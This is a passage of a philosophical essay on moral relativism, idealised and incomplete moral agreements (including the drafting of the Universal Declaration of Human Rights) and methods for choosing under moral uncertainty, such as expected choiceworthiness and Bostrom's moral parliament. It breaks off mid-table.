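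Harman has given students a similar case in which invulnerable Martians land on Earth and have no reason at all not to harm human beings. Some students agree that it wouldn't be wrong of the Martians to harm people. Others insist that it would, and when Harman reminds them that the Martians have no reason to refrain, they answer that they took this to mean no reason of *self-interest*. The whole dispute depends on what counts as a reason. Harman assumes that reasons for acting must come from an agent's own goals, desires or intentions, and openly leaves the defence of this assumption for another occasion. If the fact that an act will hurt someone is a reason for anyone not to do it, the Martians have that reason too, and at least one moral standard doesn't depend on a frame.

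Harman's view also raises a puzzle about disagreement. Suppose Jack, a vegetarian, says that eating meat is wrong, and Jill, who isn't one, says that it isn't. Harman counts both remarks as true, just as "I am sick" can be true when Jack says it even though Jill is well. But then the remarks don't contradict each other, although they certainly seem to. In the 1978 paper, Harman replies that two *relativists* who argue about this do mean to disagree, because each assumes that they share a morality. If they discover that they don't, they should stop saying simply that eating meat is or isn't wrong. That would make their language clearer, but it wouldn't settle practical questions such as what to cook when they eat together.

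### The first critic of an accepted practice

Suppose everybody in a society accepts slavery, and then one woman comes to think that it is wrong. If the group's consensus makes acts right, she is mistaken by definition and will become correct only when enough people agree with her. This is the *reformer's problem*. The consensus view seems to get things backwards, because she wants her neighbours to change their minds because of what slavery does to the slaves, and their agreement isn't what would make her right.

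Harman's version of relativism avoids the crudest form of the problem because the agreement is about what to do, not about which moral judgements are true. People can therefore misjudge what they have committed themselves to. Harman describes a society with hereditary slavery whose members also accept principles that, together with the facts, imply that nobody should own slaves. They don't notice the conflict because they believe a myth that slaves are less than human. Anyone who realises the myth is false can truly say that the owners ought to free their slaves, even if she is the only person who thinks so.

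This is a good description of how many reformers have argued, but it works only if the society's agreement contains such a conflict. Harman also imagines a slave society whose agreement contains nothing that counts against slavery. Relative to that agreement, it isn't true that the owners ought to free anyone. Harman doubts that such a society is likely, since it is arbitrary to treat people differently because of their birth, and people feel some pressure to make their attitudes coherent. But habit and self-interest may be stronger than that pressure. The slaves' best hope may then be to organise and threaten a rebellion, which would give the owners a reason to accept a broader agreement. It is uncomfortable that victims can improve their moral position by becoming more dangerous, and, as Harman notes, animals can't do this.

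It also matters who agrees. Harman stipulates that the slaves accept slavery too, but real slaves who obey because they fear the whip haven't formed the shared intention his theory requires. The consensus may then be only among owners. If so, the slaves have no duty under it to obey, but it may not require the owners to free them either.

A relativist could point out that most people belong to several groups. Perhaps the critic's church teaches that all people are equal, so that slavery is wrong relative to the church's frame and acceptable relative to the town's. Harman allows that conflicting judgements about one person can both be true if she accepts two moralities, as with Sophocles' Antigone, who must choose between burying her brother and obeying the king. A slave owner who belongs to the church is in the same position. But an owner who doesn't belong can ignore the church's frame,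 and even members need a way to decide which frame to follow.

The critic could even have a moral frame of her own. Harman describes pacifists who think it would be wrong for them to fight but won't say the same of anyone else. A frame like that doesn't help an abolitionist, who objects to what *other* people are doing.

Harman's remaining option is to limit what is relative. In the 1983 paper, he says that we can use our own principles of justice to judge another society's institutions. Likewise, the critic can say that slavery is unjust and shouldn't exist, even if she can't say that it is wrong of a particular owner to keep slaves. She can then say most of what she wanted to, but this treats the owner rather leniently. The appeal to inconsistency does better, because it gives him a reason he already recognises. Even so, her complaint is about whippings and the sale of children, and the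 appeal makes the truth of that complaint depend on what else her neighbours happen to accept.

### Agreement under better conditions

One way to protect the critic is to appeal to an idealised consensus instead of the actual one.

Hume's account of moral judgement in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) is an early example of a shared moral frame. He noticed that people feel more affection for a faithful servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom they know only from history, yet they don't conclude that the servant has the better character. They correct for distance, as they do when a faraway house looks small. They do this by taking up a *general point of view*, setting aside their own interests and considering how someone's character affects the people around him. Different observers will tend to approve of the same characters because they are judging from the same position. A slave owner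 who took up this position would have to consider how his slaves see him, and not only his family and guests, to whom he might well seem generous.

Other versions describe an ideal judge. Richard Brandt once suggested that "it would be wrong to do this" means roughly "if I were normal, impartial and fully informed, I would feel obligated not to do it". Harman reports the objection that two people could meet these conditions and still feel differently about abortion, in which case both would be right and they wouldn't be disagreeing. Boghossian thinks ideal-observer theories are very hard to state without making them empty. For example, if an impartial judge is one who gives each person's interests the weight they *deserve*, the theory assumes the answer it was supposed to supply.

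T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) appeals to principles instead of judges. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. A slave owner couldn't reasonably reject a principle forbidding slavery, because slavery burdens the slaves far more than abolition would burden him.

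Jürgen Habermas puts more weight on actual conversation. He distrusts solitary thought experiments because people are bad at guessing how things look to others. On his view, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept its likely consequences in a discussion that excludes and coerces nobody, so a unanimous vote among slave owners has no authority. But the strict reading mentioned at the start requires a consensus that people have actually reached, and by that standard a norm *against* slavery isn't valid either until owners and slaves have agreed on it. That brings back the reformer's problem, so Habermas's view protects the critic only if it is enough that people *could* agree.

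But once we idealise an agreement, it is no longer obvious that the agreement matters. Lomasky argues against Harman that if every rational and well-informed person must accept some moral claim, they must share reasons for accepting it. Those reasons then justify the claim, and the bargaining is redundant. Scanlon's theory faces a similar question. If the slaves' suffering explains why nobody could reasonably defend slavery, it seems to explain directly why slavery is wrong.

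Scanlon can reply that the test matters because it sometimes changes the verdict. In his best-known example, Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Suppose that waiting until the match ends would cause Jones 10,000 units of suffering, and that an interruption would cause each of a million viewers 1 unit. Anyone who adds up the losses will leave Jones where he is, because 1,000,000 is more than 10,000. Scanlon compares people's objections one at a time. No single viewer has an objection nearly as strong as Jones's, so the station should interrupt the broadcast.

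Most people will find Scanlon's verdict much more attractive, but it comes from his rule that viewers can't combine their objections, which is part of his account of what is *reasonable*. If reasonable people could pool their complaints, the same kind of imaginary agreement would permit leaving Jones under the equipment. A viewer who stubbornly refuses to accept the interruption doesn't change the verdict, because the refusal is unreasonable. In cases like this, the idealising conditions determine the verdict, and the agreement only expresses it.

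Agreement matters more when the conditions leave several options open. Suppose the two villages share a well that can supply only one of them each day. Nobody could reasonably reject taking alternate days or alternate weeks. Before the villages choose, a villager who draws water on a Tuesday wrongs no one, but she would wrong the other village if they had agreed that the day belonged to it.

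## Can an incomplete moral agreement be enough to act on?

The two villages that share a well can act on an agreement that leaves a great deal open. Suppose they agree to use the well on alternate days, but for different reasons. People in the first village believe God gave the water to everyone, while people in the second find taking turns easier than guarding the well. They have also promised each other that nobody will go thirsty, but they haven't decided which promise comes first if a child runs out of water on the other village's day. They have never discussed travellers, or the deer that drink from a spring nearby.

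A moral agreement can be incomplete because the parties don't share reasons or haven't ranked their principles, or because it doesn't cover some cases and some beings. How much this matters depends on what people need the agreement for. The villagers may draw water for years without noticing that their reasons differ, but when the child is thirsty, they need a ranking of their principles or someone to decide.

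### A consensus or a truce?

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) starts from the fact that people in free societies disagree about religion and the purpose of life. He thinks they always will, because only an oppressive state could keep everyone loyal to a single doctrine. He hopes they can still agree on principles of justice for their main political and economic institutions.

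In his model case, three groups support the same basic liberties. The first group's religion requires toleration. The second group follows a general moral theory, such as Kant's or Mill's. The third has no wider theory, but thinks that the political values at stake normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

Rawls contrasts this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while doing so serves its interests. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that rulers should suppress heresy, so any toleration between them was a truce. To tell the two kinds of agreement apart, Rawls asks whether each group would still support the arrangement if that group became dominant.

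Suppose, with invented figures, that peace is worth 50 units to a faith, crushing its rival is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and fighting takes away 30 units whether it wins or loses. If *w* is its chance of winning, fighting is worth 100*w* − 30, which is more than 50 only when *w* is above 0.8. Two evenly matched faiths will therefore leave each other alone, but if one becomes strong enough that its chance of winning passes 80 per cent, it will attack. Rawls's model case has no such threshold, because the believers think persecution is wrong and wouldn't attack even if they were certain to win.

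The test is hard to apply in advance. A small sect that praises toleration may mean it, or may plan to abandon it once the sect has grown. Rawls also admits that some moral theories may not pass. A utilitarian, for example, might support everyone's basic liberties now but later drop a minority's if that would increase total welfare.

He also thinks an agreement on principles is worthless unless the parties agree on how to weigh evidence and apply the principles. Two parties who both oppose cruel punishments haven't agreed on much if one relies on doctors and the other on scripture to find out what prisoners suffer.

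### Leaving theory out on purpose

Rawls looks for principles shared by people who may disagree about cases, whereas the legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more interested in people who agree about a case but not about principles. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) calls an agreement *incompletely theorised* unless the parties accept both a general theory and the steps that lead from it to a verdict. People can agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. They can also agree that a 60 mph speed limit makes sense, and that Jones broke it, without having any theory of punishment. Sunstein thinks judges should usually aim for agreements like the one about Jones, supported by a modest reason.

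One of his examples is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others suggested choosing whatever sentences would best deter crime, but nobody had evidence about the effects of small changes in punishment. The commission started from the average sentences judges had given and stated specific reasons wherever it departed from them.

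Sunstein gives seven reasons for leaving theory out, some purely practical. Judges disagree about fundamentals but still have to decide cases, they have little time, and they have to work with thousands of earlier decisions that no single theory fits. Other reasons concern how people treat each other. Judges who must go on working together show respect by not attacking each other's deepest commitments unnecessarily. People who lose in court "lose a decision, but not the world", because the judge hasn't rejected their whole outlook. Sunstein also thinks any single theory of, say, free speech is too crude for the many values involved, and that a court with a finished theory of equality would find it harder to learn.

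The argument about learning is inconclusive, since judges who are free to drop a bad analogy are also free to adopt one. The other arguments are persuasive, but mostly when applied to judges. Sunstein accepts that large moral theories belong in democratic politics, and credits them with a role in the American Civil War and the women's movement. He also concedes that agreement doesn't make a rule good. The rule "nobody under twenty may work" would be terrible even if everyone agreed on what it meant.

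### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

The most famous incomplete agreement is probably the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people with violently opposed ideologies had drawn up a list of rights together. In the Catholic Herald's version, they said, "we agree on these rights providing we are not asked why."

Maritain had set out the idea in an address to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The address is a chapter of *The Range of Reason* (Jacques Maritain Center). A Christian and a rationalist can both support a democratic charter, although each believes that only his own justification is sound. Maritain called the question of which of them is right "essentially important". But UNESCO had practical aims, so its members needed to agree only about what to do.

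The United Nations didn't write the Declaration by recording what philosophers had found all cultures to have in common, though people sometimes tell the story that way. According to an article by the anthropologist Mark Goodale in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018), UNESCO sent between 150 and 170 questionnaires about human rights to thinkers and institutions in 1947 and received about 60 replies. Most members of the UN commission drafting the Declaration didn't know the survey existed. When they found out, they voted 8 to 4 not to distribute or use UNESCO's report. *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares* (Pallares Yabur, 2018) describes Maritain's own part in the drafting as marginal.

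Goodale, in *Letters to the Contrary*, adds that UNESCO's survey couldn't have shown that human rights are universal. Some people it wrote to refused to take part because they thought such declarations were out of date. In 1947, the American Anthropological Association published a statement that stressed how much cultures differ.

The drafters did, however, do much as Maritain described. The draft of Article 1 said that human beings were "endowed by nature with reason and conscience". In the United Nations' *Draft International Declaration of Human Rights* (1948), China proposed deleting "by nature", along with "born" from the sentence before. Belgium's delegate also wanted "by nature" removed, for fear of long philosophical arguments about its meaning. According to National History Day's *The Origin of Human Rights*, the Chinese delegate, Peng Chun Chang, argued that believers could still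 find the idea of God in the article's opening words, while others could accept it too. "Born" stayed in, but "by nature" was deleted by a vote that Columbia University's *Article 1* gives as 29 to 4, with 9 abstentions.

Agreeing on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights took patience. The UN official John Humphrey wrote in his diary that Chang and the Lebanese delegate, Charles Malik, sometimes hated each other when they argued about the basis of human dignity, although Religion Unplugged's *Confucianism And The Universal Declaration Of Human Rights* (2023) notes that they also had lunch together. According to the United Nations, the committee that reviewed the draft held 81 meetings and considered 168 amendments. The General Assembly adopted the Declaration on 10 December 1948. Malay Mail (2023) reports that 48 of the 58 member states voted for it, eight abstained and two were absent.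 Those abstaining were the Soviet Union, five other communist members, South Africa under apartheid, and Saudi Arabia, which challenged the idea that men and women were equal.

Voting for the Declaration required little of governments. Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the drafting commission, explained in the Eleanor Roosevelt Papers' *The Promise of Human Rights* that it would carry moral but not legal weight, and that governments wouldn't have to change their laws immediately. A binding convention was harder to agree on, and its drafters considered splitting it into several treaties so that a government with objections to one or two articles wouldn't reject them all. The 48 votes are therefore good evidence that many governments would accept a common public standard, but much weaker evidence that they would all apply it in the same way, or at all.

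### Agreeing about cases

In the mid-1970s, the US Congress set up a commission on the ethics of research on people. Part of its job was to decide when scientists could experiment on vulnerable groups, such as young children and prisoners. Yoshimitsu and Oshiro list its eleven members as two philosophers or theologians, three physicians, two biomedical researchers, three lawyers and a representative of the public. One sceptic expected the commission to settle matters of eternal principle by a vote of six to five.

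But the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked with the commission, recalls in *Equity and Principles* (1982) that its members came close to agreement on almost everything, including quite detailed recommendations, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with easier ones. For example, suppose everyone accepts that researchers may weigh and measure a five-year-old with her parents' permission, but may not give her a dangerous drug that can't help her. The members could then ask which of the two a blood test resembles more, and in what respects.

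The commissioners began to disagree when they explained why they had reached the same verdicts. The Catholics appealed to Catholic principles, the humanists to humanist ones, and so on. Toulmin noticed that they were surer of their shared verdicts than of the principles that supposedly supported them. He concluded that the principles connected each member's verdicts with that member's other beliefs, and weren't really the foundations of those verdicts.

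Toulmin and Albert Jonsen, another philosopher who took part, later defended this way of reasoning, called *casuistry*. In a passage quoted in a review of their book *The Abuse of Casuistry*, they say that moral understanding lies mainly in recognising clear examples of kindness, cruelty, fairness and so on, which even a small child can do.

Toulmin's account counts for a lot because he was there, but it is incomplete. The National Academies' *Public Moral Discourse* points out that the commission also set out general principles, in the Belmont Report. It had good reason to do so, because it had recommended that local boards review research on human subjects, and the members of those boards hadn't heard its discussions.

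Toulmin's history of Roman law helps explain this. In early Rome, a college of priests settled disputes without giving rules or reasons. This worked because the city was small, its people had similar ideas of fairness, and they trusted the priests. Once Rome had an empire, with junior judges nobody knew and subjects with their own customs, it needed explicit rules. Similarly, eleven people who have talked for months can do without shared principles much more easily than hundreds of boards of strangers can.

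### Common morality in medicine

Beauchamp, a philosopher who also worked on the Belmont Report, and James Childress developed a general approach to medical ethics in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. They came to base it on the *common morality*, the norms that everyone committed to living morally accepts. For medicine, they group these norms under four principles, none of which always comes first: respecting people's own choices, avoiding harming them, benefiting them, and distributing benefits and burdens fairly.

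The philosopher Bernard Gert also starts from a common morality but thinks the four principles are little more than headings for things to consider. He prefers ten rules, such as "do not kill", "do not deceive" and "keep your promises". Someone who wants to break a rule must ask whether impartial, rational people would want everyone to know that anyone may break it in the same circumstances. Breaking the rule is *strongly* justified if all of them would, and only *weakly* justified if they disagree, in which case the theory doesn't settle the matter.

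The seven values found in many societies give some support to the idea of a common morality. But we risk guaranteeing the agreement by definition if we decide that anyone who rejects a norm isn't really committed to morality.

Two of the four principles can conflict. For example, a seven-year-old is bleeding badly after a road accident. She will almost certainly die without a blood transfusion and recover with one, but her parents are Jehovah's Witnesses and refuse it. The doctors want both to respect the family's choice and to benefit the child.

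One way forward is *specification*, adding detail to a norm until it yields an answer. "Respect parents' decisions about their children's treatment" might become "respect these decisions unless they amount to neglect". Nearly everyone outside the parents' faith would regard letting this girl die as neglect, so the doctors can give her blood.

Suppose instead that she is having a planned operation, and that agreeing to a transfusion if she needs one would reduce her risk of dying from 2 per cent to 1. Parents accept small risks for their children all the time, but halving a risk of death is not trivial. The new rule doesn't settle whether refusing is neglect, because people who accept the rule still disagree about what counts as neglect. Sidgwick similarly found that agreement about promises shrank once he made the rule precise.

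Or suppose that the patient is fifteen, shares her parents' faith, and understands that she will die. Doctors who accept all four principles could disagree about whether someone her age who grew up in a strict religion is making her own choice. They could try *balancing*, which means judging which principle weighs more in this case, but they would probably reach different judgments. On Gert's account, impartial people might well disagree too, so treating her and letting her refuse could both be weakly justified.

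The doctors may still agree about who should decide. If they all accept a judge's authority, the hospital can act, the night shift won't undo what the day shift has done, and the family knows where to appeal. This agreement is valuable, but it doesn't make the judge right. A doctor who believes the ruling will let a child die for no good reason still has to decide whether to follow it.

### Do vague words hide the conflict?

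Critics of such agreements object that people who sign the same vague text may have agreed only on the words. Sunstein describes legislators who set up an agency, tell it to require whatever is "feasible" or "reasonable", and leave its officials to work out what this means. After 1989, politicians in Eastern Europe adopted constitutions full of abstract provisions and then argued bitterly about how to apply them. In each case the conflict passed to other people, who may have been no better placed to resolve it.

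But a vague text hides a conflict only from people who don't already know about it. The delegates who deleted "by nature" knew what they disagreed about, and Toulmin reports that the commissioners always knew which points they weren't unanimous on. People who are unsure whether they agree can check. For example, two hospitals that have adopted the rule about neglect could give their staff the same ten cases and compare the answers. If nine match, the rule is good enough for cases like those nine, and both hospitals know they need a procedure for the tenth.

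Making everything precise can also do harm. Toulmin describes a television report about a disabled woman whose benefits didn't cover her food and rent, so she ran a telephone answering service from her bed. The local office cut her benefits because of the extra income and ordered her to repay some of what she had already received. She later killed herself. The reporter said there should be a rule to prevent this. Toulmin thought it more important that officials be able to bend the rules they already had. Discretion would probably have helped her, but only if the official using it was kind.

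### Does the bargain favour the powerful?

Powerful parties usually have the most influence over what an agreement leaves out. Goodale notes that the strongest members of the United Nations were reluctant to create anything that might threaten their prerogatives, and in 1948 much of the world was under colonial rule and had no vote. Even an agreement that seems neutral can preserve an old injustice. If judges had long punished one kind of theft, common among the poor, much more harshly than an equally damaging kind, guidelines based on average past sentences would keep that disparity. Sunstein grants that the Sentencing Commission may have built past ignorance or prejudice into its guidelines. Its members could depart from the averages for stated reasons, but only where they noticed a problem.

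Rawls's test is a partial reply. An arrangement passes only if each side would still support it after becoming stronger. Tenants who accept a landlord's terms only because they have nowhere else to go would not support those terms from a stronger position, so the test identifies agreements that rest on one side's weakness. But it misses those that people accept because they have learned to expect very little, which is one reason some philosophers turn to idealised agreement instead.

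Weaker parties can also use general language against the people who benefit from the status quo. Malay Mail credits Hansa Mehta, an Indian campaigner for women's rights, with changing "All men are born free and equal" to "All human beings". South Africa's abstention suggests that its government understood that people might use the text against it. Smaller countries also pressed for a binding convention because they thought oppressed people would feel cruelly deceived without one. Roosevelt reports that the United States then cooperated. Still, a black South African who quoted the Declaration in 1949 had no way to enforce it.

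### Those who can't take part

An agreement can protect animals and future people even though they can't sign it, refuse it or threaten to leave. Sunstein gives the example of protecting endangered species. Some people support this out of duty to nature, others because rare species help keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant or insect might yield a medicine.

Suppose these three groups each hold a third of the seats in a parliament, and they vote unanimously to protect a rare beetle. Then biologists show that the beetle has no medical use and that its ecosystem would be fine without it. Only a third of the members still have a reason to protect it, although nothing has changed for the beetle. The parties to an agreement can often do without shared reasons, because they can object if the others start to abandon it. For those who depend on the agreement but can't speak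 up, it matters much more what the parties' reasons are.

Children, animals and future people usually need someone to speak for them in a moral agreement. The research-ethics commission, for example, worked out consent procedures for research on five-year-olds without having any as members. Adults can represent children fairly well because they have been children themselves, they know roughly what harms a child, and the child may one day tell them that they got it wrong. Pigs are harder to represent. People know that pigs feel pain and hunger, but a pig can't tell its representative about a mistake. Nobody knows who future people will be or what they will want, though they will almost certainly need clean water.

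A representative also needs some authority, and the moral consensus may not provide any. Gert says rational people may never agree on whom morality protects. That seems accurate, but it would be a mistake to treat their disagreement as permission to leave anyone out. Malik wanted to keep "reason and conscience" in Article 1 because they distinguish human beings from animals. But the governments that voted for human rights were dealing with a different question, so their vote doesn't show they agreed that animals have no rights.

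### Enough for which task?

Like a rough model, an incomplete agreement can be adequate for one decision and useless for another. The parties should be able to expect to do the same thing in most of the cases likely to come up, though they needn't share reasons for doing it. For the remaining cases, they need to agree in advance on how to decide, because choosing a judge is much harder once everyone knows which side she will favour.

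The parties should also be willing to keep to the agreement if they become more powerful. The people it burdens need a real chance to refuse, and those who can't refuse need someone whose job is to argue for them. How strictly to apply these conditions depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could correct it, so an agreement may be good enough for a six-month trial but not for a permanent change.

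By these standards, the villagers can go on drawing water on alternate days. They know what each side will do on an ordinary day, and they can change the arrangement next month if it turns out to be unfair. They should name someone now to decide what to do about thirsty children. But suppose both villages want to drill a deeper well, which would give everyone water every day for thirty years and then leave the ground dry. Every living villager might vote for it, and that would be enough to get the well dug. Their agreement still wouldn't justify digging it, because nobody has spoken for the deer or for the people who will live there in forty years.

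## What does a reasonable ethics need beyond models and agreement?

A villager voting on the deeper well may know exactly when the water will run out and how all her neighbours will vote, and still not know how much she owes to people who haven't been born. A better survey of the groundwater won't answer that question, and another meeting won't either if her neighbours are as unsure as she is. She needs a way to choose while she is unsure about morality itself. She may also have a duty to look into the question before she votes, and the villages will need some way to notice if they have made a moral mistake.

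### Choosing while unsure about morality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a seventeenth-century dispute among Catholic theologians about moral uncertainty. Jansenists thought people should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Jesuits were more permissive and might allow an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it.

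The simplest modern rule is to follow whichever moral theory one finds most likely. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that this gives absurd results. Suppose a woman is 2 per cent confident in utilitarianism and 98 per cent confident in *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so her 98 per cent is spread over 98 slightly different versions, at 1 per cent each. Utilitarianism is then the theory she finds most likely, so under the rule she must follow it, although she is almost certain that it is false. If she counted the 98 versions as one theory, she would have to follow prioritarianism instead.

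Choosing the *option* most likely to be permissible wouldn't depend on how she counts theories, but it fails for the same reason it failed for Jill and the three drugs. In a case from MacAskill and colleagues, Susan is evenly split over whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. One option is permissible if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. Another is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong either way. Susan should surely choose the third, even though she is certain it isn't permissible.

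Johan Gustafsson, one of the philosophers who defended following the most likely theory, has since given up that view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, following this rule can lead a person to make a series of choices that is worse in expectation than an available alternative on *every* theory they take seriously.

MacAskill and colleagues propose *maximising expected choiceworthiness* instead. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. We calculate its expected choiceworthiness like expected value, using our *credence* (degree of confidence) in each theory as the probability.

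The cook from the first section was unsure whether it is wrong to serve lamb. Suppose that serving lamb is worth 1 if it is harmless and −100 if it is seriously wrong, and that serving lentils is worth 0 either way. If she has 20 per cent credence that lamb is seriously wrong, its expected choiceworthiness is:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2

So she should serve lentils, although she thinks lamb is probably fine.

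This treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. The best argument for doing so is that people often can't tell which kind they have. Suppose a woman is sure that she shouldn't eat an animal that counts as a person, but unsure whether chickens count. She may not know whether she needs more facts about chickens' experiences or a better understanding of what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

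It can make sense to give probabilities to moral theories even though basic moral truths couldn't have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π couldn't have been otherwise either, but someone who hasn't worked it out can sensibly pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is a 7.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson objects that people who hedge in this way care about doing the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, when they should care about the people and animals involved. This fairly describes some anxious people, but the cook can also hesitate out of concern for the lamb, which may matter a great deal.

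### When small credences take over

If the cook's credence that lamb is seriously wrong is *c*, the expected choiceworthiness of serving it is (1 − c) − 100c, or 1 − 101c. This is lower than the expected choiceworthiness of serving lentils when c is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. Few people who have thought about a disputed moral question can honestly claim to be 99 per cent sure of the answer. If the serious wrong scored −10,000 instead of −100, the threshold would be about 0.01 per cent. A theory can therefore have more influence over her choices because its values are more extreme, even if nobody has found a better argument for it.

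In the most extreme case that MacAskill and colleagues discuss, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism, on which lying is worth 9.99 more than doing nothing, and 1 per cent in an absolutist view on which lying is never permissible. If we treat "never permissible" as an infinite loss, the expected choiceworthiness of lying is minus infinity, and Doug should let ten people die. But he should also have some credence in a view on which letting them die is infinitely wrong. Then both options have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, so comparing them gives him no reason to choose one over the other.

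MacAskill and colleagues reply that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, since there is a tiny chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. They expect the same solution to work for both kinds of uncertainty. They may be right, but nobody has found a satisfactory solution yet.

One proposal is to ignore very small probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that they can add up. Someone who ignores an independent 1-in-1,000 risk on each of 1,000 occasions has about a 63 per cent chance of suffering at least one of the losses. This objection is weaker for moral credences. If the cook has 1-in-1,000 credence that serving lamb is seriously wrong, and serves it 1,000 times, either all the dinners are wrong or none are. The probability that she has done something seriously wrong is therefore still 1 in 1,000, although if she has, she has done it 1,000 times.

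Another proposal is to cap how much can be at stake. But then saving a third person's life might have to count for less because someone has already saved two others, which is hard to believe.

In practice, the cautious option often carries moral risks too. MacAskill and colleagues use an estimate of about $3,200 to save a life in a poor country. A vegetarian diet that cost an extra $1.53 a week would use up that much in forty years. If the cook might have a duty to give the money away, lentils are no longer worth 0 on every theory. Her small credences then favor different options, and she has to estimate them instead of looking for the option that sounds safest.

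### Comparing theories, or letting them bargain

The cook's sum also assumes that the 1 and the −100 are on the same scale, although they come from rival theories. MacAskill and colleagues show how much depends on this. On what they call ordinary morality, a unit of human welfare counts 10,000 times as much as a unit of animal welfare. Someone who thinks that the two should count equally could mean that animals matter far more than people suppose, or that human beings matter far less. With illustrative figures for the diner's benefit and the animal's suffering, the meals score:

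| Meal | Ordinary morality | Equal, because animals matter more | Equal, because people matter less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 99 | −9,900 | −0.99 |
| Vegetarian | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |

If she is unsure whether to accept ordinary morality or the first kind of equality, she should avoid chicken once her credence in equality is above about 0.9 per cent. For the second kind, the threshold is about 98.9 per cent. Yet the two kinds of equality rank every possible choice the same way, so it is hard to see what could be evidence for one over the other.

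Rival theories sometimes share enough to be compared on a common scale. If two people agree about the value of happiness and disagree only about whether beauty matters too, we can measure both views in units of happiness. Utilitarianism and Kant's ethics have no such common unit. For these cases, MacAskill and colleagues suggest adjusting the scales so that every theory's scores vary by the same amount across the options, which stops a theory from gaining influence just because its numbers are bigger. The adjustment depends on which options we include, and there may be no principled way to choose them.

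In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) describes a different approach that he was developing with Ord. We imagine a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and we do what the parliament decides. To stop the largest group from winning everything, we also imagine that the delegates believe each option's chance of being chosen equals its share of the votes.

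In Bostrom's example, someone gives 90 per cent to egoism, the view that he should serve only his own interests, and 10 per cent to total utilitarianism. Suppose the parliament must decide whether he will give away some of his income and whether he will volunteer on Saturdays. With invented figures, the gift costs the egoists 5 units and is worth 1,000 to the utilitarians, while volunteering costs the egoists 60 and is worth 10 to the utilitarians:

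- With no deal, each proposal seems to have a 10 per cent chance. The egoists expect to lose 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 6.5, and the utilitarians expect to gain 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 10 = 101.
- If the utilitarians give up the Saturdays in return for the gift, the egoists lose 5 and the utilitarians gain 1,000.

Both sides prefer the deal, so he gives some money away and keeps his weekends. Each side judges the deal in its own units, so nobody has to compare them. The parliament also handles Doug's case well, because the one absolutist delegate in a hundred can offer the others little that they would value as much as ten lives.

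Bostrom calls the parliament a metaphor and doesn't think it is exactly right. It leaves open how the delegates bargain, and the result could depend on who makes the first offer. The parliament still seems a better guide than a single sum when the theories have little in common. The sum is simpler and easier to check when they differ only about how much one thing matters.

Someone could also be unsure which of these methods to use, which brings back Smith's regress of guides for choosing guides. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a partly reassuring result by Philip Trammell. Under moderately strong assumptions, the rival methods increasingly agree about the options as a person moves up the levels of this regress, so she can become certain what to do while still unsure which method is correct.

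### When is there a duty to find out more?

John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", had captained a slave ship. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that he was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade at the time. He came to look back on it with horror only later in life, after abolitionists had begun to seriously challenge the trade. Newton knew as well as anyone what happened on slave ships, so his ignorance was mainly moral.

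Peels would excuse Newton unless he had knowingly neglected his duties as an inquirer. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues that ignorance of basic moral principles is no excuse. Neither view leaves much room for degrees of blame, which this case seems to need. The people chained below his deck plainly objected to the slave trade, and he made his living by ignoring them. That makes his ignorance much more blameworthy than an honest mistake about a difficult question.

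Aristotle lived among slaves, but an essay in The Philosopher explains that slavery seemed unavoidable to ancient thinkers because they couldn't see how else the work would get done. This may excuse him for failing to propose abolition, but it is a weaker excuse for thinking that some people were suited to be slaves. Blame also depends on whether people had been warned. A British shopper in 1750 might never have heard anyone criticise the sugar trade, but one who still hadn't thought about it in 1800 had probably avoided the subject deliberately.

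How much effort someone owes depends on what is at stake and on whether the effort could change what she does. MacAskill and colleagues apply the method for valuing factual information to *moral information*, which includes any argument, experience or intuition that should change someone's basic moral beliefs.

In their example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. Bed nets would provide 100,000 extra years of healthy human life. Campaigns against battery cages would improve the lives of 380 million hens, each for about a year. She has 99 per cent credence that improving the hens' lives has no value, and 1 per cent credence that each hen's better year is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The expected value of the campaigns is therefore 0.01 × 3.8 million = 38,000 healthy human years, less than the nets' 100,000, so she should buy the nets.

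If she could learn the truth first, there is a 1 per cent chance that she would switch and gain 3.7 million years. That is worth 37,000 years in expectation, or $3.7 million at her price of $100 a year. Suppose instead that she could only find out which view the philosophical arguments favour. The most she should pay depends on how reliable she thinks philosophers' arguments are:

| How often the arguments favour the truth | Her credence that hens matter, if the arguments say so | Most she should pay |
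|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | $3.7 million |
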